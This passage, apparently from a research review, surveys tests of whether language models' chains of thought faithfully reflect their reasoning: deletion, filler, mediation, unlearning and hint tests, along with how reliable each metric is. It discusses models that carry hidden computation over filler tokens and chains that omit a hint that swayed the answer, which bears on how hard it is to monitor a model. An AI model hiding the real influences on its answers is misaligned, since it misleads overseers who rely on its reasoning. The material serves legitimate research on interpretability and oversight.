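With the options in their original order, the smallest Pythia model looks as unfaithful as possible, since its answers never change when the chain is removed. When the options are reordered between the two runs, its answers match only as often as random guesses among four options would. The model's tendency to pick the same position also inflated its score on TruthfulQA, where the correct option in the original data is always A. It scored 100% without a chain, but 26% once the options were shuffled.

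Across models and tasks, the uncorrected score had almost no linear relationship with accuracy ($R^2 = 0.025$). After normalisation, $R^2$ rose to 0.74, so a straight line based on accuracy accounted for about three quarters of the variation. With different option orders, it was 0.86. The uncorrected score hid this relationship because weak models gave matching answers when they favoured certain letters, and strong models gave matching answers when they were right both times.

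Normalisation flattened most of the V-shaped pattern in the Pythia models, but larger Llama 2 models still gave matching answers more often than smaller ones. Matches began to rise at about 1 billion parameters for Pythia and below 7 billion for Llama 2, compared with 13 billion in the 2023 study.

Bentham and colleagues advise against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness. They argue that if the measure were valid, capable models would have to be reasoning differently from their plausible explanations whenever they did a task well. That seems right, though the measure may reflect more than accuracy. Llama 2 7B's answers matched on 67% of ARC Easy questions when the options were in different orders. If errors were independent, about 55% would match, even allowing for wrong answers that coincide by chance. The excess could mean that some questions are hard both with and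 without a chain, or that some reasoning is post-hoc, but we can't tell which from the match rate.

### Questions the model fails without a chain

We could remove the confound by testing only questions that the model gets wrong without a chain, as Nikankin and colleagues did before searching for important steps. This works for the two invented models because, on the remaining questions, the no-chain answer never matches the chain's answer, so removing the chain always changes the answer.

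But discarding the questions that a model can answer without the chain leaves only 10 in every 100 for the stronger model, compared with 70 for the weaker one. Based on the 2023 accuracy figures, this filter would keep 72% of AQuA but only 4% of ARC Easy. The few easy questions that a good model fails may be ambiguous or badly marked. The discarded questions are also the ones where we would most like to know whether the chain affected the answer.

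Models can't solve some problems without a chain, but the set of such problems shrinks as models improve. Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* estimates that Claude Opus 4.5, answering without a chain, can solve half of the competition maths problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes, and that this time has been doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 estimated the human times, so the 3.5-minute figure is less reliable than one based on timing people.

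A model may also fail a question when it has to answer immediately but succeed when given some meaningless text first. In that case the model needed extra computation, and the filter would wrongly count it as needing the reasoning in the chain.

### When filler text helps

The 2023 filler test found that dots gave no benefit, but *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small models can learn to compute over filler with suitable training. However, when the training examples mixed filler with chains whose steps adapted to the particular problem, performance with filler stayed at the baseline on the longer problems.

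More recent models can use filler without such training. In December 2025, Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reported that Opus 4.5 solved 45% of fairly easy competition maths problems when forced to answer immediately, and 51% when the prompt included filler before the answer, such as counting up from 1. Repeating the problem had a similar effect. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* found large gains for the most capable models on questions that require combining several facts.

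In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauner, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found the effect in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
| Find the last letter of a name the model has to recall | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
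| Solve a chain of equations | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 |

On an easier task, adding one recalled fact to a given number, DeepSeek V3 improved from 54% to about 72% with filler. Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet all helped, but scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question didn't help. Qwen 3 480B gained a little on the letter task and nothing on addition, so the benefit varies even among large models.

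Brauner and colleagues used the *logit lens* to see what happens at the filler dots. This method converts a model's internal state partway through its computation into the word the model would produce if the computation stopped there. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts correctly, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second appeared later, and the sum appeared just before the answer. When it was wrong, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

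They also copied the stored internal states for the dots from one question into another. Both questions required adding the same number, but to different facts, so their answers differed. Before the copying, the first question's answer ranked about 96th among the model's possible outputs. Afterwards it ranked about 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots therefore carried information that affected the result.

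For such models, deleting a chain and replacing it with dots are different tests. If DeepSeek V3 were right 95% of the time on the equations with a chain (an invented figure), deleting the chain would lower its accuracy by 64 percentage points, but replacing it with dots would lower it by only 34. The filter for questions a model can't answer unaided also needs to account for filler. DeepSeek V3 failed 46% of the one-fact questions without filler, but could solve at least two fifths of those with it. A stricter filter would keep only questions that the model also fails with filler.

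Brauner and colleagues compared dots with written reasoning on 500 of the equation problems, which helps show whether a written chain also hides a separate computation. With dots, the intermediate values were spread across the filler, in much the same order as the model forms them when it answers immediately. With written reasoning, each value appeared in the internal states just before the model wrote it down. This suggests DeepSeek V3 was working out the steps as it wrote them, at least on this task. But the examples in the prompt forced it to write in a fixed format, and the logit lens could miss a computation that the model represents in some other way.

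### Separating the two paths

*Causal mediation analysis* divides an effect into a direct part and a part that passes through something in between. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) applies it to chains of thought by swapping questions and chains. In one example, the question is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the chain explains that they represent different elements. The altered question replaces Vulcan with Neptune, and its chain explains that both are gods of the sea.

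Write $Y_{00}$ for the answer to the original question with its own chain, $Y_{01}$ for the answer to the original question with the altered question's chain, and $Y_{10}$ for the answer to the altered question with the original chain. The effects are average differences in accuracy:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \text{Acc}(Y_{00}) - \text{Acc}(Y_{01})$$

$$\text{direct effect} = \text{Acc}(Y_{00}) - \text{Acc}(Y_{10})$$

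A model that follows its chain should call Poseidon and Vulcan similar when it receives the Neptune chain. If the swapped chain always led to a wrong answer, the indirect effect would be 95 points for each of the two invented models. How well each model does without a chain wouldn't affect this, because the swap supplies evidence for another answer as well as removing evidence for the original one.

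The table gives the results for two models, in percentage points. StrategyQA consists of questions like the one about Poseidon, and the causal task asks about causes in short stories.

| Task | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

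On school maths, the swapped chain hurt ChatGPT much more than GPT-4, which fits the idea that stronger models depend less on their chains. On the other two tasks, it hurt GPT-4 more. As with inserted mistakes, a large effect is good evidence that a model uses its chain, but a small one is ambiguous. Paul and colleagues treat a small indirect effect as a sign that a model doesn't reliably use its reasoning, but the model may instead detect that the chain doesn't match the question and disregard it, as when a question about Vulcan comes with a chain about Neptune.

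Macar and colleagues found a less conspicuous way to isolate the path through the chain. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 questions from MMLU with a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", that pointed to a wrong answer. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the frequency of that answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they:

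1. cut the chain after each sentence in turn;
2. placed the shortened chain after the same question, with the hint removed;
3. let the model finish the chain and answer 100 times.

Because the new prompt doesn't contain the hint, any increase in the hinted answer must come through the transplanted text. The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the chain was transplanted, and the increase was usually gradual, without a jump at any one sentence. So the model used these chains, even though they left out an important cause of the answer. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices about which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. In the full set of chains, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

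The rise towards the end of the chain is less informative than the rise in the middle, because every selected chain led to the hinted answer and its last sentences probably argue for it openly. The transplant measures only one of the paths. A tester could estimate the hint's direct contribution by letting the model continue from the same sentence with the hint still in the prompt, then comparing the two sets of answers.

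### Answering subquestions separately

Testers can also weaken the direct path by changing how the model answers. In *factored decomposition*, the model breaks a question into subquestions and answers each in a separate context that doesn't include the original question. For the television problem, one subquestion might be "What is 24% of 30%?" A model given only this subquestion can't work backwards from the answer options or be swayed by a hint about option C.

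*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compared answering subquestions in separate contexts with an ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model writes and answers its subquestions in a single context. In tests with biased prompts, the separate contexts gave the most faithful reasoning. The single-context version looked less faithful than an ordinary chain on these tests but more faithful when the testers cut or altered the reasoning. It ranked above the ordinary chain overall on a simple average of the scores, but the paper gives no reason for weighting the tests equally.

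Separate contexts don't block every direct path from the question to the answer. Whatever writes the subquestions has to read the original question, and could build a bias into them. The model that gives the final answer also needs the original question, and may be able to answer it without the subanswers. Some subquestions made no sense outside their original context, yet the model could still reach the right final answer, so the written reasoning can't be all that produced it in those cases.

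### Removing the knowledge from the model

Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may store the information in a chain's steps in their *parameters*, the numbers a model learns in training. If so, deleting "Refraction means bending light" from the chain achieves little, because the model still knows it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, try to delete the knowledge itself:

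1. The model answers a question with a chain and without one. Only questions where the two answers agree go into the results.
2. The chain is split into sentences, and the model receives further training that makes the main words of one sentence less likely. A second part of the training tries to preserve its behaviour on unrelated text.
3. The altered model answers the question again, without a chain.
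4. The experimenters restore the original model and repeat the process for the next sentence.

Write $m_i$ for the model after it has unlearned step $i$. The effect of the step is

$$m(y \mid x, \varnothing) - m_i(y \mid x, \varnothing)$$

Unlearning a reasoning step resembles comprehensiveness, except that it deletes the step from the model instead of the text. A chain counts as faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer.

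The experiments covered four models of up to 8 billion parameters and five sets of questions. Unlearning changed more answers than adding mistakes in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3 8B on ARC Challenge, unlearning changed 39.6% of answers, compared with 16.2% for mistakes. But for Phi-3 on StrategyQA, unlearning changed only 22.2%, compared with 49.7% for mistakes. Unlearning suits factual questions better than arithmetic, because a fact is easier to remove than the ability to multiply.

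Because the altered model never sees a chain, this test, unlike the others, measures whether the model's direct answer depends on the knowledge that the chain describes. A model could ignore its chain completely and still score well if the chain accurately described how the model reaches the answer without it. This makes the method useful for investigating a possibility that Lanham and colleagues raised but couldn't test, that post-hoc reasoning may still be accurate.

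Tutek and colleagues regard their score as a lower bound on faithfulness, because the unlearning may fail or the model may have another way to reach the answer. But the score can also be too high if the unlearning damages the model in other ways. When they checked for this, the altered models kept their answers on at least 94% of unrelated questions from the same dataset and scored almost as well as before on MMLU.

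Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, used a stricter control. They made the model unlearn a sentence from an unrelated chain, or the original sentence with its words shuffled. For Llama 3 8B, averaged over four datasets, the share of questions with a changed answer was:

| What the model unlearned | Answer changed |
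|---|---|
| The real step | 36.3% |
| The step with its words shuffled | 24.7% |
| An irrelevant step | 22.1% |

In one example, the model changed its answer to a question about refracting light after unlearning a sentence about things taking decades to decompose. Subtracting the result for irrelevant steps leaves only 14.2 percentage points that the chain's content might explain.

The earlier checks could have missed this because they average over single edits, while a chain counts as faithful if *any* edit changes the answer. The procedure tests the answer after each of five rounds of training on every step, so with a five-step chain the answer has 25 chances to change. If it had an independent 2% chance of changing by accident at each test, it would change at least once about 40% of the time. Successive rounds on the same step are closely related, so the rate would be lower than that,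 but still well above 2%. Mitsuhashi and colleagues did find that longer chains scored higher, whether the steps were irrelevant or real.

They caution that subtraction may not remove exactly the right amount, since a model can sometimes work out what a shuffled sentence meant. The difference between real steps and controls was much smaller for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 than for the 8-billion-parameter model. They suggest that larger models may have more routes to an answer, so removing one piece of knowledge matters less, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, redundancy is as much a problem for unlearning as for deletion.

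## Do the tests recognise reasoning known to be faithful?

Mitsuhashi and colleagues checked the unlearning test by giving it irrelevant sentences, which a good metric should score near zero. Other faithfulness metrics need similar checks. Researchers can sometimes build a pair of explanations in which one is very probably more faithful, then check whether the metric rates that one as more faithful. They compare explanations because nobody can see a model's whole process and mark a single explanation right or wrong.

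### Real and random importance scores

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, called the rate at which a metric makes the right choice its *diagnosticity*. For a metric $F$ and two explanations $u$ and $v$,

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means the metric scores $u$ as more faithful. A metric that scores at random and never gives a tie gets 50%.

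Chan and colleagues used word scores from methods such as LIME and gradients as the more faithful explanation in each pair. For the less faithful one, they gave each word a random number between 0 and 1. The scores from these methods are very likely to be more faithful because, unlike the random numbers, they depend on how the model behaves. The random numbers may still be more faithful in some pairs, but Chan and colleagues prove that if the chance of this is below $\varepsilon$ for every pair, the measured diagnosticity is off by less than $\varepsilon$.

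They built 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers. Comprehensiveness was correct 76.7% of the time on average for BERT, a pretrained language model, and 75.5% for a simpler neural network. Sufficiency was correct 73.6% and 75.1% of the time. A cruder test, based only on whether deleting the top word changes the predicted class, was correct 8.1% and 10.5% of the time, mostly because deleting one word seldom changes the class, and when it doesn't, the test can't separate the two explanations.

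ERASER's metrics did best overall of the six, but they still scored random numbers above real explanations about a quarter of the time. The comparison may also overstate how well they work, because one of the real methods scores each word by the fall in probability when that word is deleted, which is nearly what comprehensiveness measures. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) later found much lower diagnosticity for normalised versions of the two metrics, at 0.394 for comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency. "Soft" versions, which take the size of each word's importance score into account, reached 0.529 and 0.462. The studies don't contradict each other, since their datasets were only partly the same, but the metrics' diagnosticity is clearly not fixed at 75%.

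Random text can't serve the same purpose as random word scores when the explanation is a chain of thought. Random scores still form a ranking, which a metric can process like any other, but a string of random words isn't an explanation. A metric could reject it for incoherence and still fail to detect a fluent but false explanation.

### Same answer, different reasons

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* gets around this by changing what a model believes. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", Zaman and Srivastava make one copy of a model believe that Rihanna is a researcher and another believe that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. They then give the first copy two explanations, one saying that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both are fluent and support the answer, but a good metric should score the first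 higher because only that one matches what this copy believes.

If $M$ is the edited model, $u_i$ the matching explanation for question $i$, $v_i$ the other one, and $Z$ the set of pairs, the diagnosticity is

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u_i, v_i) \in Z} \mathbf{1}\left[F_M(u_i) > F_M(v_i)\right]$$

In the main experiments the edit is just a new fact at the start of the prompt, which the model has to accept. There are four tasks:

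- **Fact-checking** uses questions like the one about Rihanna.
- **Analogy** asks the model to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". One copy can use the fact that both cities are capitals. The other has been told of different capitals, and can use only the fact that each city is in its country.
- **Object counting** asks, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. A copy that believes a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture still answers two.
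- **Multi-hop reasoning** uses questions that take several facts, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. One copy believes that Genghis Khan had seven children and the other eleven, but both numbers are higher than Caesar's three.

The table gives the diagnosticity of the four chain-of-thought tests for Qwen 2.5 7B, then Gemma 2 9B. The tests here use changes in probability, and guessing would score 0.5.

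| Test | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrase | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |

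Every metric in the study often failed to beat chance. The paraphrase test was the most reliable, but it was significantly better than chance in only five of its eight results, and its best score was 0.609. No metric did significantly better than chance on the multi-hop questions, perhaps because the two explanations share many steps.

### Scores below chance

Some of these scores are too low to be noise. With filler, Gemma scored 0.280 on fact-checking, which means the test usually rated the explanation that *didn't* match the model's beliefs as more faithful. Redundancy could explain this, although the paper doesn't propose it. Gemma's prompt already describes Rihanna as a researcher, so an explanation that repeats this adds little, and removing it should change the probability little. An explanation that calls her a lawyer adds something new, so removing it may change the probability more.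 The filler test treats a larger change as a sign of faithfulness, so it would rate the wrong explanation as more faithful.

The paraphrase test counts changes in the opposite direction, so the same effect would raise its score. Results for a larger model, Qwen 2.5 72B, fit this reading. On object counting, it scored 0.084 with filler and 0.936 with paraphrase. If this reading is right, some of the paraphrase test's success comes from how it is scored rather than from an ability to recognise good reasoning.

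It would also mean that the benchmark evaluates the deletion tests on how well they identify text that describes the model's reason, when they were designed only to measure a text's influence on the answer.

The one impressive result for filler, 0.824 for Qwen on fact-checking, fell to 0.459 when Zaman and Srivastava edited the model's parameters instead of its prompt, and to 0.475 when the model wrote the explanations itself. They report correlations of about 0.9 or more between the results of the two editing methods, but these figures include two other metrics that score almost zero under both, which overstates the agreement for the chain-of-thought tests.

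The synthetic explanations in the main experiments have a clear advantage because they always mention the edited fact, which the models' own explanations often omitted. But they are off-policy, so their unfamiliar wording might affect a metric's scores. The models were also small, though tests on Qwen models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters showed no consistent improvement with size.

The benchmark also depends on the edits working, so the researchers measured how often the edited model gave the matching explanation a higher probability than the other one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but did so less than half the time on the analogy task, probably because the new facts contradicted well-known ones about capital cities. The analogy scores are therefore weak evidence about the metrics, since we don't know which explanation was faithful.

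### Binary and continuous scores

On Qwen, the continuous versions of the four tests beat the binary versions, which record only whether the answer changes, in all 16 comparisons. On fact-checking, the filler test scored 0.008 in binary form and 0.824 in continuous form, and the paraphrase test scored 0.278 in binary form and 0.561 in continuous form.

Much of this gap comes from ties. The formula counts a pair as a success only if the matching explanation scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure. Suppose filler changes the answer in 10% of cases with either explanation, independently. On a binary test, the matching explanation would then score higher in 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% of pairs, the other would score higher in 9%, and the remaining 82% would be ties. The test's diagnosticity would be 0.09, even though each explanation scores higher equally often. Counting each tie as half a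 success would raise it to 0.50.

So the binary scores shouldn't be compared with a baseline of 0.5. A score near zero means that the test seldom separates the two explanations, not that it is nearly always wrong. These frequent ties are a good reason to record probabilities where possible.

### Labels from human readers

Another approach is to have people label real chains. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected over 1,000 chains from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions came from LogiQA, TruthfulQA, AQuA and the biomedical part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions. Two experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful, discussed their disagreements, and discarded the chains they couldn't agree on.

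The table shows how well four tests agreed with these labels, measured by Cohen's kappa and averaged here over the four models. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Test | LogiQA | TruthfulQA | AQuA | HLE biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding mistakes | 17 | 23 | 34 | 5 |
| Step deletion | 0 | 9 | 19 | 7 |
| Early answering | −3 | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| Paraphrase | 11 | 27 | 15 | 4 |

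The adding-mistakes test did best on AQuA's algebra problems. Shen and colleagues attribute this to each step in a calculation depending on earlier ones, which makes an edit more likely to affect something that matters. Unlike the usual paraphrase test, theirs used rewording that could distort or reverse the meaning, and an unchanged answer counted against the chain.

The main measure is F1, which can make a weak test look good. Early answering had an F1 of 63.2 for Gemini on the biomedical questions, but its kappa was only 8.7.

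A language model asked to judge whether each chain was faithful agreed with the annotators much more than the deletion tests did, with an average kappa of 45 on LogiQA and 55 on AQuA. This doesn't show that it was better at detecting faithfulness, because the annotators had only the text to go on. They looked for visible signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations, and the model read the same text with a prompt that described similar faults. In one case the annotators marked a chain unfaithful because it "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning", but they had no evidence outside the text to confirm this.

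Jacovi and Goldberg raised this problem about human ratings. Shen and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the model's actual reasoning, and leave it to future work to find out whether the visible signs match it. Annotators were told to ignore whether the answer was correct, but they labelled 52% of chains with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers, so the labels may partly reflect the quality of the reasoning. A deletion test that disagrees with these labels might be wrong, or it might have found a dependence that readers can't see.

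*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) re-analyses what appears to be the same human-labelled benchmark, using a score based on removing steps. It concludes that detection with such metrics fails where the models are wrong. It also finds that the benchmark's documentation gave meanings for the four label codes that didn't match the data. The labels were sound, but anyone relying on the documentation could have misread them.

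### Consistency or faithfulness?

Results like these would not surprise Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), who argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that none of the existing tests measures faithfulness. A tester changes some text and checks whether the new output fits the old one. This shows whether the model is consistent with itself, but not whether its explanation matches the computation behind the answer.

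They regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model might use one set of parameters to choose answers and another to write explanations, and still produce answers and explanations that agree. It could also contradict itself while using the same parameters for both. They think we can't judge whether a model's explanation is faithful without looking inside the model, and that even then it would be unclear how much the computations behind the answer and the explanation must overlap.

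They also object that we learn little from corrupting a chain if the model can answer without it. When they ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the tests gave very different results.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares each input word's contribution to the answer with its contribution to the explanation. It estimates the contributions by hiding many random combinations of words. If "singer" had a large effect on the answer about Rihanna but hardly any on the explanation, the score would be low. They consider this a small step towards the model's internals, but still call it a measure of self-consistency.

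The knowledge-editing benchmark doesn't observe the model's internal process either, but it partly addresses the problem by controlling one cause of the answer, which gives testers some grounds for saying which explanation is right. CC-SHAP didn't do much better on this benchmark than the tests it was meant to improve on. For chains of thought, it scored between 0.49 and 0.60 on the three tasks with more reliable edits.

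I think the word "self-consistency" suits explanations written after an answer better than it suits chains of thought. Deleting such an explanation can't change the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and is part of the model's input, so it may help produce the answer. If editing the chain changes the answer, we have learned something about what caused the answer, though not how the model used the text.

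A chain of thought can also be faithful without passing these tests. For example, a reasoning model whose chain openly corrects an inserted mistake fails the original version of the test.

*Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be self-consistent. It accepts that tests like those of Lanham and colleagues can be seen as forms of self-consistency, and proposes using such measures as training objectives. This might make chains of thought more useful, but if Parcalabescu and Frank are right, a model could become more consistent without becoming more faithful.

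### When a chain omits a hint

Disagreement between tests matters most for the hint test, because many claims that chains are unfaithful are based on it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava ran other tests on chains that had failed the hint test. They used three kinds of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking an option. Each hint pointed to an answer the model hadn't originally chosen.

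In three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the chains that led to the hinted answer did not acknowledge the hint. But many of those chains passed the filler test or the unlearning test. For the professor hint, the table gives the share that passed, with the number of chains in brackets.

| Model | Filler, ARC Easy | Unlearning, ARC Easy | Filler, StrategyQA | Unlearning, StrategyQA |
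|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 45% (531/1,181) | 34% (239/711) | 0% (0/83) | 0% (0/83) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39% (61/158) | 65% (54/83) | 18% (12/68) | 84% (47/56) |
| Llama 3 8B | 56% (44/78) | 89% (25/28) | 13% (2/16) | 73% (11/15) |

Llama 3.2 3B passed the unlearning test on at least 50% of the chains known to be faithful, with every hint and dataset. Larger models gave mixed results. Qwen3 32B passed the filler test on 72% of these chains with one combination of hint and dataset, and on none with another.

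The unlearning figures are probably too high because the experiment had no control like the irrelevant sentences Mitsuhashi and colleagues used. The filler results use the binary version of the test, which hardly ever separated matching from mismatched explanations in the same researchers' benchmark. Neither test checks whether the chain gives the model's reason for its answer, so a chain that carries the hint's influence without mentioning the hint can pass the filler test and fail the hint test, with both results correct.

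Zaman and Srivastava use mediation analysis to separate the hint's direct influence from its influence through the chain. Write $p_h$ for the probability of the hinted answer, $x$ and $x_h$ for the question without and with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ for the chains that the model wrote for each. The average effects are

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

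The direct effect is the change in the answer when the hint is added but the original chain is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out but the chain it produced is used. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significantly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the chains didn't mention the hint. The direct effect was usually larger for hints in the metadata, which give the answer away, and the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares. Macar and colleagues' results with transplanted chains also suggest that chains influence the answer. These chains therefore do more than justify a choice the model has already made, but they still omit the hint that influenced it.

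### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that many chains that fail the hint test are incomplete rather than unfaithful. A few sentences can't describe all of a model's computation, which is spread across many layers and parameters at once, so an omission doesn't prove that the rest is false. They claim only that a missing hint isn't enough to show that a chain is unfaithful, not that all chains are faithful. I find this limited argument convincing.

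Their evidence that omission explains *much* of the failure is weaker. They reason that if a chain omitted the hint only because it was selective, other chains for the same question should sometimes mention it. They sampled 128 chains per question and adapted a formula from code generation. If $n$ of these chains give the hinted answer and $m$ of those acknowledge the hint, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ chains does so is

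$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black squares hints, the small models' scores hardly rose. The paper attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but this experiment gave the models more attempts without allowing more tokens in each, and mentioning a professor takes only a few words.

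The formula can also give a high score to a model that rarely acknowledges the hint. If 10 of 100 chains acknowledge it, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is about 0.84, yet someone who reads a single chain will still find no acknowledgment 90% of the time. The researchers argue that the curves differ between hints, which counts against the idea that models are only occasionally faithful. But the curves would also differ if models were occasionally faithful at a different rate for each hint. If a model acknowledged a hint in one chain per thousand, the chance of at least one acknowledgment in 16 chains would be only about 1.6%, and the curve would look flat.

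The language model that judged whether a chain acknowledged the hint was also unreliable. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but it found only 31% of the chains that acknowledged the hint, and only 36% of the chains it flagged actually did so. The researchers repeated the filler and unlearning tests using only chains that contained no words from the hint, and the overall pattern held. The faithful@k results remain uncertain, because a small rate of false positives can add up over 16 attempts.

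The larger objection is that some omissions matter much more than others. A chain can leave out thousands of small influences without misleading anyone, but the hint test covers only cases where adding the hint changed the answer to the hinted one. Someone who reads a sound-looking argument for C, with no mention of the professor, will wrongly expect the model to choose C without the professor's opinion too. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work that treated this as a question of *monitorability* and found that models can seem faithful yet be hard to monitor when they omit key factors.

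Zaman and Srivastava suggest that an explanation has enough detail if an observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction. They note that a chain could meet this standard without mentioning the hint, since an argument for C is enough to predict the answer C. A stricter standard would require the observer to predict what the model does when the hint is removed. A chain that omits the hint would usually fail this test, whether we call the chain incomplete or unfaithful.
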